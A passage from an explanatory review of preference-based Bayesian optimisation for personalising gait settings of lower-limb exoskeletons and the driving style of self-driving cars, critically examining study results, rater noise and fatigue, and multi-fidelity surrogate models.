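3. It fits the surrogate to all the answers so far, but computes predictions only for these gaits.
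4. It draws one random curve over them, and the wearer walks in the gait where that curve is highest.
5. The wearer compares this gait with the previous one. If she has no preference, the algorithm records nothing.
6. She may also suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step.

With ten gaits on each line, the surrogate has to cover at most 68 gaits by the thirtieth trial, since each of the 29 earlier trials adds at most two gaits, one tried and one suggested. This limit doesn't depend on the number of settings.

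But thirty lines cover very little of a six-dimensional space. Tucker and colleagues expect the method to work best when preferences have a simple structure, for example if people who like short steps also like quick ones. Keeping the earlier gaits as candidates also helps. A good gait that loses one comparison by accident can be compared again, whereas GLISp never compares such a run a second time.

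### Suggestions from the wearer

Researchers call the wearer's suggestions coactive feedback. If she walks with 12 cm steps and asks for slightly longer ones, the algorithm picks a gait that fits her request, perhaps one with 13 cm steps, and records that she prefers it to the one she just tried. Her suggestion shows which way to change the gait, which an ordinary comparison doesn't. But she has never walked in the suggested gait, so the algorithm treats her prediction as if she had tried both gaits and compared them.

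In their description of the POLAR software, Tucker and colleagues give the example of a wearer who asks for a faster gait and then finds faster gaits uncomfortable. They recommend assuming more noise in suggestions than in comparisons, so that suggestions influence the surrogate less. The formula in the 2020 study uses one noise level for both.

That study tested the value of suggestions on 100 randomly generated functions of six settings. The simulated search reached good gaits in about 20 trials with suggestions and took longer without them. But the test was biased towards suggestions in two ways. The program kept a simulated suggestion only if it was an improvement, so the simulated wearer never gave bad advice. The formula for the test functions, as printed, also simplifies to a linear function, so the best gait always lies at a corner of the search space, and if longer steps are better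 at one point, they are better across the whole range. A real wearer who likes medium steps may ask for longer ones and get steps that are too long.

Tucker and colleagues also tested LineCoSpar with noisy comparisons on a standard six-variable function with values from 0 to about 3.3. The simulated rater's choices followed the logistic (Bradley–Terry) model, with c as the noise level. The algorithm still worked reasonably well with c up to 0.5. At that level, the rater picks the better of two settings 88% of the time when their true values differ by 1, 73% when they differ by 0.5 and only 55% when they differ by 0.1. So the search can tolerate a rater who is nearly guessing between similar gaits, as long as she usually recognises large differences. The simulated errors were independent, but a real wearer's errors may all be biased in the same direction as she tires. The human trial also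 didn't measure how consistent the wearers were, so their noise level is unknown.

### Six newcomers and thirty gaits

Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton took part in the human trial. LineCoSpar tuned six settings for each of them:

- step length, from 8 to 18 cm
- step duration, from 0.85 to 1.15 seconds
- step width, from 25 to 30 cm
- maximum step height, from 6.5 to 7.5 cm
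- sideways tilt of the pelvis (roll), from 5.5 to 9.5 degrees
- forward tilt of the pelvis (pitch), from 10.5 to 14.5 degrees

After an hour of setting up, each person spent about an hour walking in 30 gaits. They decided when to start and stop, and could repeat a gait if they were unsure. Then, without telling them, the researchers began a validation phase, in which each person compared the gait the algorithm predicted to be best with four random ones.

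| Subject | Height | Step length | Step duration | Step width | Wins for the predicted best gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 m | 8.4 cm | 0.94 s | 27.8 cm | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 1.67 m | 13.6 cm | 1.04 s | 28.5 cm | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | 1.64 m | 13.7 cm | 0.92 s | 27.9 cm | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | 1.80 m | 12.7 cm | 0.99 s | 26.8 cm | 1 of 4 |
| 5 | 1.63 m | 16.1 cm | 1.05 s | 25.8 cm | 4 of 4 |
| 6 | 1.66 m | 17.7 cm | 1.11 s | 25.6 cm | 4 of 4 |

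The predicted gaits won 20 of the 24 comparisons. They also differed a good deal from person to person, and a designer might not have guessed how from body size, since the tallest person ended up with the shortest steps.

Each person's four comparisons all involve the same predicted gait, so they are not independent. If that gait were just another random one, it would be equally likely to come anywhere in the wearer's ranking of the five, and it would win all four comparisons one time in five. Six people would then produce 20 or more wins about 1.3% of the time. That is more than the chance for 24 independent coin tosses, which is less than 0.1%, but the result is still decent evidence that the algorithm learned something about the group.

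For any one person, four comparisons show very little. A gait better than 80% of the library would win all four 41% of the time, so it would often look as good as the best gait. Subject 4's result is more informative, because a gait that good would win one comparison or none only about 3% of the time. Probably either the search failed for this person or their answers were erratic, but the study doesn't explore which.

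Tucker and colleagues also report a statistically significant correlation between how often the algorithm visited a region and the utility it predicted there. The algorithm is built to visit regions where it predicts high utility, so this correlation is not evidence that wearers liked the gaits in those regions.

Random gaits are also a weak basis for comparison, because in a clinic the alternative would be a gait picked by an experienced operator. *User-aligned and Robust Bipedal Locomotion* (Li, 2026) describes a comparison with an expert's tuning, but for turning on the spot instead of walking. One able-bodied person tried 100 turns, 50 chosen by ROIAL and 50 by LineCoSpar, from 275,400 combinations of six settings. An expert had already tuned the same movement by hand over about two months, and judged the hand-tuned and algorithm-tuned results comparable.

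Li describes the two sets of settings as very close except for one setting, which shifts the centre of mass. But the step heights also differ, at 5 cm for both steps in the algorithm's version and 0 in the expert's. Quite different settings seem able to produce similar turns, which makes a good turn easier to find. The algorithm's hundred trials, against the expert's two months, are the best evidence so far that comparisons save work. But this evidence comes from one person and one movement, and the expert isn't reported to have judged the two versions blind.

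### Looking for the formula behind the choices

If the wearers' choices followed a simple formula, engineers could put it into the program that generates the gaits and skip much of the tuning. Tucker and colleagues looked for one using a standard simplification of walking, the linear inverted pendulum. It treats the person and the machine as a single mass at a constant height z, supported at the centre of pressure, the point where the ground's push acts on the feet. The horizontal acceleration of the mass is

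(g/z) × (position of the mass − position of the centre of pressure)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the mass is one metre up and 5 cm ahead of the centre of pressure, it accelerates forwards at about 0.5 metres per second squared. If it is directly above, it doesn't accelerate at all.

Tucker and colleagues derived two opposing measures from this model. The static measure is the squared distance between the mass and the centre of pressure, which is low for a cautious walk that stays balanced over the feet. The dynamic measure is the squared distance between the swinging foot and where it should land. They associate low values of it with dynamic stability, in which the body is partly falling and each step catches it. A third, combined measure is a weighted sum of four terms, including the dynamic measure, with weights fitted to the wearers' choices in the validation phase.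 A measure predicts a choice correctly if the preferred gait has the lower value.

| Choices predicted correctly | Subject 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic measure | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Static measure | 50% | 75% | 37.5% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Combined cost, fitted to the other five people | 75% | 100% | 62.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 87.5% |

According to the paper's summary, the dynamic measure and the combined cost both "capture the preferences of five of the six subjects", with subject 5 as the outlier. This is fair for the combined cost, if "capture" means doing better than chance, but wrong for the dynamic measure. That measure beats chance for only three subjects, equals it for subject 3 and does worse for subject 6, whose choices fit the static measure twice as well. Averaged over all six subjects, the static measure does slightly better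 than the dynamic one, at 65% against 62.5%. Tucker's thesis repeats the summary and the figures unchanged.

The figures need some caution. Many are multiples of an eighth, although each person made only four validation comparisons, and the study doesn't explain why. Subject 5 preferred the shared gait in all four comparisons, so a measure gets a perfect score if it gives that gait the lowest value of the five. A measure unrelated to comfort would do this one time in five. The fitted weights are also hard to interpret, because two of the four are negative on average. One of these rewards a gait for keeping the centre of mass far from its goal.

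### When one score cannot suit everyone

The specification gaps in the earlier cases came from flawed formulas. For example, a cost function that counts only energy leads to a controller that does nothing, and a better formula would fix that. The exoskeleton trial suggests that gaps can also come from differences between people. A designer who had studied subjects 1 and 2 could have written the dynamic measure, checked it against all their choices and found no errors. The same formula would have recommended the wrong gait to subject 5 almost every time. It would describe well what some people want, but no rewording would make it fit the others, because they want something else.

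More data from other people doesn't necessarily help either. When Tucker and colleagues fitted the combined cost to five other people and used it to predict subject 5's choices, it was right 12.5% of the time, much worse than guessing. Including subject 5's own choices in the fit raised the figure only to 62.5%.

Averaging the gaits would be no better. The mean of the six preferred step lengths is 13.7 cm, which is close to ideal for subjects 2 and 3 but more than 5 cm too long for subject 1 and 4 cm too short for subject 6, in a range of only 10 cm.

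Comparisons avoid the problem only if each person's answers are kept separate. Suppose six wearers compare gaits A and B, and four prefer A while two prefer B. If an engineer pools the answers, the logistic model treats them as coming from a single rater who modestly prefers A and is often unsure, even though all six wearers may have been quite certain. The model can represent disagreement between people only as noise, so the result doesn't show that two of them prefer B.

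The table doesn't establish how much the six wearers disagreed, because each had only one session and the random search might have led the same person to a different gait on another day. Having subjects 1 and 5 each compare their own gait with the other's, without knowing which was which, would have tested this directly. Better evidence comes from the ROIAL study, which covered the whole range of gaits instead of narrowing the search to one. According to Tucker, all three of its wearers strongly disliked the smallest pelvis tilts in either direction, but they disagreed about step length and duration. This suggests that engineers could rule out the tilts everyone dislikes and let the wearer choose the length and duration of the steps.

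### Two wearers with paraplegia

The volunteers in these trials could walk without a machine, unlike the people Atalante is for. Tucker and colleagues expected wearers with paraplegia to have different preferences, and Tucker's thesis describes a later trial with two people who had complete motor paraplegia. One had used Atalante for more than 300 hours and the other for fewer than 30.

The gaits came from a library certified for clinics in Europe and varied in step length, steps per minute, and an offset that shifts the centre of mass forwards or backwards. The offset matters because the standard body data used to model wearers poorly describes how weight is distributed in people with paraplegia. On the first day, ROIAL chose 15 gaits for each person, who labelled them from "very bad" to "good". On the second day, LineCoSpar chose another 15 gaits for one person and 25 for the other.

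The first day's maps were similar for both people, but the final gaits differed. One had 11 cm steps at 74 per minute, and the other had 13 cm steps at 80 per minute. (Both theses print the lengths as 0.11 and 0.13 cm, evidently meaning metres.) Without a repeat session, it is impossible to tell whether these small differences came from the wearers or the search.

There was time for only one check per person. Each walked in the predicted best gait without being told which it was, and both labelled it "good", the highest of the four categories. This is encouraging but weaker than the validation with the able-bodied volunteers, because there was no random gait to compare it with, and the wearers may have found many other gaits good too. The operator also ended each session when they felt the algorithm had found a comfortable enough gait, so someone other than the wearer was again judging comfort.

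Even the wearer can't feel everything that matters. Both people had grade A injuries, the most severe on the standard scale, which usually leave no movement and little or no feeling below the injury. They probably judged the gaits mainly by balance and by what they felt in the upper body, so a strap that pressed too hard on a leg might not have affected their answers. To avoid pressure sores, the researchers stopped for five minutes every 20 minutes, whatever the wearer said.

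## Hip exoskeletons and the fatigue of the person who rates

Atalante does the walking for its wearer, but lighter exoskeletons only help the wearer walk. A typical hip exoskeleton is a belt with two motors that push the thighs backwards and forwards as she walks. She can compare two settings in about a minute, but each comparison requires more walking. By the end of a session she may be tired, bored or used to the machine.

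In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to find each wearer's favourite settings with as few questions as possible, because they expected long sessions to tire people and spoil the search. Their search worked well after 20 comparisons. There is much less evidence about fatigue, because most studies that mention it did not measure it.

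### Six settings in twenty comparisons

The exoskeleton weighs 3.8 kg. Its motors apply a torque, or turning force, that follows a curve over each stride. The curve's highest point, its lowest point and one point in between determine its shape. Each has a time and a torque, which makes six settings.

Five people without disabilities took part, all already familiar with the device. In each session they walked with 20 pairs of curves and said which curve in each pair they preferred. They did this at three walking speeds. A session took about 21 minutes, including a short validation phase that compared the tuned curve with random ones. They chose the tuned curve 90.7% of the time, which matches 136 of 150 choices if each person made five choices in each of two sessions at every speed.

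Most of the wrong choices came when the random curve was similar to the tuned one. This is expected if the tuned curve was good, but it also means that the 90.7% depends on how different the random curves were from the tuned one.

The algorithm uses the pairwise Gaussian process from the earlier cases. It saves questions by changing where it looks for new settings, which Liu and colleagues call adaptive sampling. After every answer, it gives each curve tried so far a weight:

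weight of curve i = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + … + exp(u_N))

where uᵢ is the surrogate's estimate of how much the wearer likes curve i. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the weighted settings and draws 90% of its new candidates from there. The other 10% come from anywhere in the allowed range, in case the best settings lie elsewhere.

Suppose the wearer has tried peak torques of 4, 6 and 8 newton metres, and the estimates are 0, 1 and 2. The weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the new candidates centre on 7.15 newton metres with a standard deviation of 1.3. Without the weights, they would centre on 6. The algorithm then picks two candidate curves with high values of μ + √β σ, using a larger β for one to encourage exploration. Both values of β shrink by 1% per round, to 82% of their starting value after 20 rounds, so most of the narrowing comes from the sampling.

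Liu and colleagues show that the search settles faster with adaptive sampling than without it. This is weak evidence for adaptive sampling, because a search that draws most of its candidates near the curves it currently ranks highest will settle whether or not those curves are good. A better test, in two people, found that peak muscle activity was 5.8% higher at 0.6 metres per second and 20.5% higher at 1.0 metres per second with curves from a search without adaptive sampling. But Liu and colleagues don't report asking these two people which curve they preferred.

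### Whether people prefer what saves energy

According to the study's summary, the tuned curves reduced metabolic rate, the energy the body uses, by 14.5% to 15.4% "compared to unassisted walking", which here means wearing the 3.8 kg exoskeleton with its assistance off. Compared with walking without the device, the savings were 8.6%, 9.3% and 13.0% at the three speeds, and 4.5% on an 800-metre outdoor route. Only two or three people did these tests. The summary also reports that muscle activity fell by 6.7% to 31.5% compared with walking without the exoskeleton.

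Neither baseline shows how much the 20 questions contributed. For that, the researchers would also have needed to measure energy use with a sensible untuned curve. They did compare the tuned curves with random ones, again in two people, and average peak muscle activity was 19.0% and 22.8% higher with the random curves at the two slower speeds. So the choice of curve matters, but a good default might have achieved most of the energy saving.

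In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had eleven people who had never worn an exoskeleton tune one without an algorithm. The participants adjusted four timings with a thumbstick while walking and stopped when they liked the result, which took 10.9 minutes on average. They then used 16.6% less energy than with the motors at zero torque, and an estimated 13.1% less than without the device.

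The researchers also moved each preferred timing by 4% and 8% of a stride in both directions. None of the four timings had a significant effect on the energy saved. With only 11 people and a noisy measurement, the test could have missed small effects. Still, if moving a timing by 8% of a stride hardly changes the energy used, the wearers probably preferred their own timings for a reason other than saving energy, such as comfort.

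Energy use is also slow to measure. *Human-in-the-loop optimization of hip assistance with a soft exosuit during walking* (Ding, Kim and colleagues, 2018) names long protocols and noisy signals as the main difficulties of tuning by energy use. Liu and colleagues had people walk for five minutes per measurement and used only the last three minutes. At that rate, measuring the 40 curves of one session would take more than three hours.

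For healthy walkers, then, comfort and saving energy seem fairly compatible. *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization* (Choe, Chappell and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper conflict. Nine stroke survivors walked with a device that electrically stimulates the calf muscles to strengthen the push-off. The researchers varied the timing and strength of the stimulation, and fitted one surrogate model to each person's answers and others to measurements of their gait.

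The models predicted a median gain of 0.068 newton-seconds per kilogram over walking without stimulation at the settings best for push-off, but a loss of 0.030 at the patients' favourite settings. The settings best for push-off also scored below average on preference. A therapist who tuned the device only by asking patients which settings they preferred could therefore make their push-off worse.

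Choe and colleagues suggest maximising preference while penalising settings that the models predict will worsen the gait. On a scale where each person's average is 0 and maximum is 1, the median predicted preference was −0.12 at the settings that were best for individual gait measures, and 0.55 when preference was maximised with penalties for ten measures. These values were calculated from recorded data, and nobody has yet walked with the resulting settings. But the idea is sensible because it lets the patient choose among settings that should do no harm.

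### How many questions other methods ask

*Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025) reports that eight healthy people tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton called eWalk with only 12 comparisons. In each comparison, they walked for 20 seconds with one torque curve, 5 seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with another curve. Twelve comparisons take nine minutes, not counting the time to answer. LineCoSpar also tuned six settings, in 30 gaits. Liu and colleagues overlook both results when they say that earlier preference-based methods typically handled up to four settings.

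Ramella and colleagues needed so few questions because their algorithm only chose among 40 ready-made curves and assumed that the latent objective was a weighted sum of the six settings. Such a sum can represent a preference for strong or weak torque, but not for medium torque.

Lee, Shetty and colleagues (2023) tuned four settings in *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons using sample efficient active learning*. Liu and colleagues put that study's budget at 50 rounds, not including the data from earlier wearers. Those data trained a neural network to rank new settings before they were shown to the next person, according to the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*.

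The soft back exosuit in *Preference-based assistance optimization for lifting and lowering with a soft back exosuit* (Arens, Quirk and colleagues, 2025) has only two settings, one for help with lifting and one for help with lowering. Each search used 12 forced choices. Taddei, Koppen and colleagues tuned a powered knee prosthesis in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2026), first on a coarse grid of settings and then over a continuous range.

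| | Device | Settings | Comparisons in one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Hip exoskeleton | 6 | 20 |
| Ramella and colleagues | Hip exoskeleton | 6 | 12 |
| Lee and colleagues | Ankle exoskeleton | 4 | 50 |
| Arens and colleagues | Back exosuit | 2 | 12 |
| Taddei and colleagues, grid | Knee prosthesis | 4 | about 10, after 5 random pairs |
| Taddei and colleagues, continuous | Knee prosthesis | 4 | about 35, after 15 random pairs |

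Liu and colleagues also list a 2022 exoskeleton method by Slade and colleagues as preference-based, but give no number of rounds for it. The method used a classifier to pick the better of two settings from the movement of the joints. Because no person made the comparisons, it has no question budget in this sense.

These numbers don't show which algorithm is the most efficient, because the studies used different devices, search ranges and final tests. A fair comparison would have the same wearers use two algorithms on the same device, then choose blind between the two results.

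### Differences too small to feel

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person can detect reliably. To measure it, researchers repeatedly present two stimuli and ask which is stronger. People are nearly always right when the difference is large, but only about half the time when it is tiny. Researchers commonly define the just-noticeable difference as the one people get right 75% of the time. Arens and colleagues measured it separately for the lifting and the lowering assistance, holding one constant while varying the other, and used the results to choose better pairs to compare.

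If perception follows the same bell curve as the probit model, people will correctly judge a pair half a just-noticeable difference apart about 63% of the time, and a pair a quarter apart about 57% of the time. The wearer walks as far to compare these pairs as any others, but her answers are close to chance.

People don't avoid such pairs on their own. When Schäfer and colleagues let wearers adjust the timings freely, eight wearers made the smallest possible change at least once. That change was 0.5% of a stride, or about five thousandths of a second.

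Taddei and colleagues noticed that wearers sometimes struggled to tell settings apart, particularly towards the end of a search, when the algorithm was comparing settings within a small promising region. They recommend a minimum distance between the two settings in a pair. This makes the result slightly coarser, which matters little for comfort if the wearer can't feel the difference, but could matter for a gait measurement that she also can't feel.

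The eWalk study may have used some of its questions on a setting that wearers could not feel. After the search, Ramella and colleagues compared each wearer's preferred curve with altered versions. For four of the eight wearers, this validation failed when the altered setting was the rise times, which determine how gradually the torque builds up. The change was 7% of a stride, in a range only 10% wide. Ramella and colleagues conclude that people care less about the rise once the peak is right, but 12 questions may also have been too few to learn the rise times. In their summary, they report only that wearers' choices "remain consistent".

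Even with a minimum distance between curves, some answers will be random, because a wearer may clearly feel the exoskeleton push earlier with one curve than with another and still like both equally.

### Four things called fatigue

Papers on preference tuning often mention "user fatigue" without saying what it does to the answers. At least four different things can go wrong over a session:

| | What happens to the answers | Evidence |
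|---|---|---|
| Bodily tiredness | They become more random, or the wearer starts to want more help | Liu and Ramella give it as a motive, Taddei suspects it, and none of them measured it |
| Lapsing attention | They become random, or follow a habit such as always choosing the first option | Choe looked for such habits |
| Changing taste | They stay consistent but point to new settings | Ingraham measured the effect of experience |
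| Fading memory | The wearer compares the present run with a vague impression of the other | Ramella kept the walks short to prevent it |

Heart rate and metabolic rate would have been useful signs of tiredness, but Liu and colleagues measured them only when they tested the finished curves. Nobody reports them for the sessions in which people answered questions.

Taddei and colleagues come closest to showing that people's answers get worse as the questions go on. A 59-year-old with an above-knee amputation answered 15 opening questions and then about 35 in each of three searches. The predicted best settings soon became fairly stable in the first two searches but kept changing in the third. Taddei and colleagues suggest that fatigue had made the answers noisier.

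The validation doesn't clearly support fatigue as the explanation. The wearer compared the result of each search with three random settings and preferred it in six of the nine comparisons, or 67%. Random choices would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. The result of the first search won all three of its comparisons, the second won one and the third won two, so the third search, when the wearer was supposedly tired, did slightly better than the second. Two able-bodied people and another amputee had used the shorter grid version, and they recognised their preferred settings 93% of the time. That could be because they answered fewer questions, but they were also different people using a different algorithm.

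Fatigue is also hard to infer from the answers because a good search makes its pairs more and more alike, so even a fresh wearer would seem less consistent towards the end. To separate this effect from fatigue, researchers would have to repeat some early pairs late in the session. None of the sessions that Liu, Ramella, Taddei and Choe described included this check.

Choe and colleagues checked for order bias. People compared the first setting with the second, the second with the third, and so on. Someone who always chose the earlier one would produce a latent objective that fell steadily throughout the session. The researchers had arranged the settings so that neither timing nor strength drifted in one direction, which made such a trend suspicious. They discarded every set of answers with a significant trend.

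The test removed 2 of the 27 sets of judgements from patients, who had judged safety, comfort and assistance separately, and 16 of the 288 sets from 36 clinicians, who had judged the same walks on video. The clinicians were not walking, so bodily tiredness can't explain their bias. But the test can't distinguish a careless rater from one who honestly likes each setting more than the last because she is getting used to the device, so it would discard the judgements of both.

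The best evidence is for changes in what people prefer. In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) let people adjust the strength and timing of an ankle exoskeleton's assistance without seeing the numbers. Schäfer and colleagues say the wearers could reliably find their preferred assistance again by feel alone. From their figures, one search seems to have taken about two minutes, with about 26 settings tried. But according to the University of Michigan (2022), first-time users wanted more assistance as they gained experience, and experienced users wanted much more than beginners.

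A wearer's preferences can be consistent within a session and still change by the following week. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which people needed about 109 minutes of walking, spread over several days, before further practice stopped saving them energy. Someone who tunes an exoskeleton in her first 20 minutes is therefore choosing settings as a beginner, and she may prefer different ones after more practice.

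### What noisy answers cost

The rater in the first probit example picked the better run 76% of the time. If tiredness doubles the noise in her judgements, that falls to 64%. An engineer who wants to be 90% sure which of two settings the wearer prefers can ask about the same pair repeatedly and take the majority answer. This takes five repeats if each answer is right 76% of the time, but 21 if it is right 64% of the time. With eWalk's timings, the wearer would have to walk for almost 16 minutes instead of less than four.

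A real algorithm rarely repeats a pair, because its surrogate also learns from neighbouring settings. But the loss is similar if we count information. An answer that is right with probability p carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of possibilities. This comes to 0.205 bits at 76% and 0.057 at 64%. Twelve answers at 76% could at best narrow eWalk's 40 curves to about seven. At 64%, about 25 would remain.

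Both calculations assume that errors are independent. If the wearer always favours the second option, or her taste has changed since the morning, repeating the question only increases the algorithm's confidence in the wrong answer. Twenty-one repeats would also tire her further.

### Asking less, resting and forgetting

Asking fewer questions helps with all four problems, and the results from 12 to 20 comparisons are encouraging. Adaptive sampling reduces the number of questions by concentrating on options near early favourites, so a few bad answers at the start can skew the search. Data from earlier wearers can also reduce the number, but only if the new wearer resembles them. The Atalante trial showed that a formula fitted to five people can predict the sixth badly.

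Schäfer and colleagues avoided preference questions by letting wearers adjust the settings themselves. Participants tried about 30 settings each, but in 97.5% of cases they changed only one timing at a time, and some never tried large parts of the range. Wearers who search this way could miss a combination that works only when two timings change together.

Allowing ties means the wearer doesn't have to invent a preference. LineCoSpar ignores ties. In their continuous method, Taddei and colleagues ask about another pair instead, which requires more walking. Liu and colleagues record a tie as two opposite votes, one for each setting. This pulls the two estimates together, as it should, because under the probit model two opposite votes are about 3.4 times as likely for equal settings as for a pair where the wearer prefers one 92% of the time. They say the votes leave the estimated liking unchanged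 and only reduce the uncertainty, but that is true only if the surrogate's estimates for the two settings were already equal. Recording opposite votes seems the best of the three treatments, though none of these studies compared them.

Breaks are easy to provide and should help with tired legs. Liu and colleagues gave people a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking and kept each day under two hours, but they had no comparison group without breaks. A break between the two runs of a pair may make the first run harder to remember, so the best time for a break is after an answer. Keeping breaks from separating compared runs is harder in methods such as LineCoSpar, which compare each new run with the previous one.

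Taddei and colleagues also propose letting the surrogate take account of time. It could treat answers late in a session as noisier, or treat answers given far apart in time as less closely related. They have not tested either version. The first suits a wearer who is getting tired, because her early answers deserve more weight, while the second suits one who is getting used to the machine, because her late answers do. An algorithm that multiplied the weight of every old answer by 0.95 at each new question would count 20 answers as roughly 13. That loss is reasonable if her preferences have changed, but if she is only tired, the algorithm gives the least weight to her best answers.

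Repeated pairs could show which correction to use. At the end of a session, the wearer could try several of her early pairs again, with the order swapped. If she is tired, her answers should change without a clear pattern. If she is choosing by position, she will keep picking the first run or the second, whichever setting it contains. If her taste has changed, she should reverse some choices in a consistent direction, for example towards stronger assistance. A handful of repeats would be too few to judge one person, but pooled over all the wearers in a study, they would measure how consistent the answers are, which many papers only make assumptions about.

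## Passengers choosing how a self-driving car drives

Car passengers, like exoskeleton wearers, have to experience every run they compare, including the unpleasant ones. Their tastes also differ, and fast corners that one passenger enjoys can make another feel sick. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, working with Volkswagen, have looked for ways to fit a car's driving style to its passenger in fewer test drives. Their algorithms start with a rough estimate of what people like, based on recordings of human drivers, and correct it using the passenger's answers.

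### Five weights and too many drives

Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, use a model predictive controller to plan the car's speed and path. For each short stretch of road, the planner calculates

(1 + w₁ × speeding up² + w₂ × braking² + w₃ × cornering² + w₄ × forward jerk² + w₅ × sideways jerk²) × time taken

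and it looks for the drive with the lowest total. The first three squares are accelerations. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. The 1 makes the planner count travel time. If w₃ is 0.25, a second of cornering at 2 metres per second squared adds 0.25 × 4 = 1, so it is as bad as arriving a second later. The five weights are the settings to tune.

Theiner and colleagues found that tuning more than three of a self-driving car's settings from comparisons alone took an impractical number of drives. Five settings with five values each give 3,125 combinations, many of which are uncomfortable for passengers.

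The three-setting limit was observed with only one planner and one algorithm. Zhu tuned five settings for her simulated overtaking car in 49 comparisons, and exoskeleton wearers have tuned six settings in 12 to 30 comparisons. But nobody knew the best settings in those studies, so a mediocre result could have been mistaken for a good one. The Darmstadt group used simulated passengers whose underlying preferences they knew, so they could see how far each search was from the best settings.

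### A virtual decision-maker

The 2025 remedy is a program that answers comparisons in the passenger's place before she gets into the car:

1. Several advanced drivers drove 22 laps of a 2.4-kilometre track, with instructions to drive either comfortably or quickly. The recordings contain five driving styles.
2. A Gaussian process learns from the recordings how people usually drive at each point of the track and how much they vary there.
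3. The planner drives the track in simulation with each of the 3,125 combinations of weights. The more probable a simulated drive is under the model of human driving, the higher its score.
4. The program turns these scores into comparisons, in which the higher score always wins. It keeps the 243 pairs with the largest differences, out of more than 4.8 million.
5. The preference model starts with these 243 answers and then adds the passenger's own.

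Theiner and colleagues chose pairs with large differences so that the search wouldn't be confined to the area near the virtual decision-maker's favourite. Such pairs mostly consist of a plausible drive and a terrible one. Comparing them helps the search avoid the terrible regions but gives little information about which of two plausible styles is better, which is what the passenger is there to decide.

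The preference model also gives less weight to the virtual answers. It uses the probit formula for both kinds of answer, but with a noise level of βσ for the virtual ones, where σ is the passenger's noise level and β is a large number the engineer chooses.

### A cheap score with a correction

Turning the simulated scores into comparisons discards information, because a comparison records which behaviour scored higher but not by how much. In their 2026 study, Theiner and colleagues keep the scores as numbers and combine them with the passenger's comparisons in one surrogate. This is a multi-fidelity model, meaning it joins plentiful but less accurate data with scarce but more accurate data. Here the simulated scores are the less accurate data, because they are a proxy for what the passenger wants.

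The first of their two versions is autoregressive. In its general form it says

g_high(x) = ρ g_low(x) + δ(x)

Here g_low is the proxy score at settings x, g_high is the passenger's latent objective, and ρ scales the proxy. The correction δ is a separate Gaussian process that models the proxy's error.

Theiner and colleagues drop ρ when the passenger gives only comparisons. Her choices don't reveal the scale of g_high, because only its ratio to the noise matters. So instead of shrinking the proxy, the model can enlarge the correction. The chance that she prefers A to B becomes

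Φ( (g_low(A) + δ(A) − g_low(B) − δ(B)) / √(2σ² + V) )

where g_low now stands for the surrogate's best estimate of the proxy score and V for its remaining uncertainty about the difference between the two scores.

Suppose the planner also had a setting for following distance. (The Darmstadt planner had no such setting.) The proxy comes from drivers who brake smoothly but follow the car in front closely. The passenger likes smooth driving too, but wants a longer gap:

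| | Proxy score | Correction | Passenger's latent objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerky, 1-second gap | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Jerky, 2-second gap | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Smooth, 1-second gap | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Smooth, 2-second gap | 2 | +1 | 3 |

Before the passenger answers any questions, the surrogate ranks smooth driving with a 1-second gap first. The correction depends only on the gap, so a few comparisons between short and long gaps are enough to correct the ranking. She never has to sit through a jerky drive to show that she dislikes it. Without the proxy, the algorithm would have to learn her preferences for both smoothness and gap from her answers.

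The second version is a coregionalisation model, which builds both scores from the same ingredients. With two sources, it amounts to

g_low = s_low u₁

g_high = s_high (ρ u₁ + √(1 − ρ²) u₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are independent Gaussian processes with the same smoothness, and s_low and s_high set the scales. This ρ is a correlation between 0 and 1, and the model starts with a belief that it is close to 1.

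In this form, the second version is also a rescaled proxy plus a correction. But its correction has to vary with each setting as readily as the proxy does, while a separate δ can learn that only the gap needs correcting. The second version also has a single correlation for the whole range of settings. If the passenger keeps contradicting the proxy about gaps, the model will rely less on the proxy for smoothness too, even though the proxy was right about smoothness.

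### Savings with simulated passengers

No real passenger took part in either evaluation. The 2025 evaluation used four of the five recorded styles in the virtual decision-maker, and the fifth stood in for the passenger. In one run, standard preferential Bayesian optimisation needed about 60 comparisons to get as close to the best settings as the new method did with its first. Each comparison takes two laps, so 60 would take 120 laps, or 288 kilometres, which is almost five hours of driving at 60 km/h. The new method also did better on average over five trials and proposed fewer extreme styles. In a rare direct comparison between the two, GLISp did about as well as the standard Bayesian method with the same number of laps.

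In 2026, the algorithm collected 100 proxy scores in simulation before the first comparison. The method that used only comparisons needed 10 to 15 comparisons, or 20 to 30 drives, to match what both multi-fidelity versions had achieved from the proxy scores. The autoregressive version gave more consistent results over five trials. Theiner and colleagues suspect that the other version estimated its correlation poorly because it had so little data.

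The reported saving is thus much smaller in the later study, though both tuned the same five weights. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 study tracked the best drive so far, while the 2026 study tracked the settings the algorithm recommended. The later study also improved the standard method by replacing the Laplace approximation with sampling. The three-setting limit may therefore have come partly from the earlier algorithm.

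### How many answers overrule the proxy

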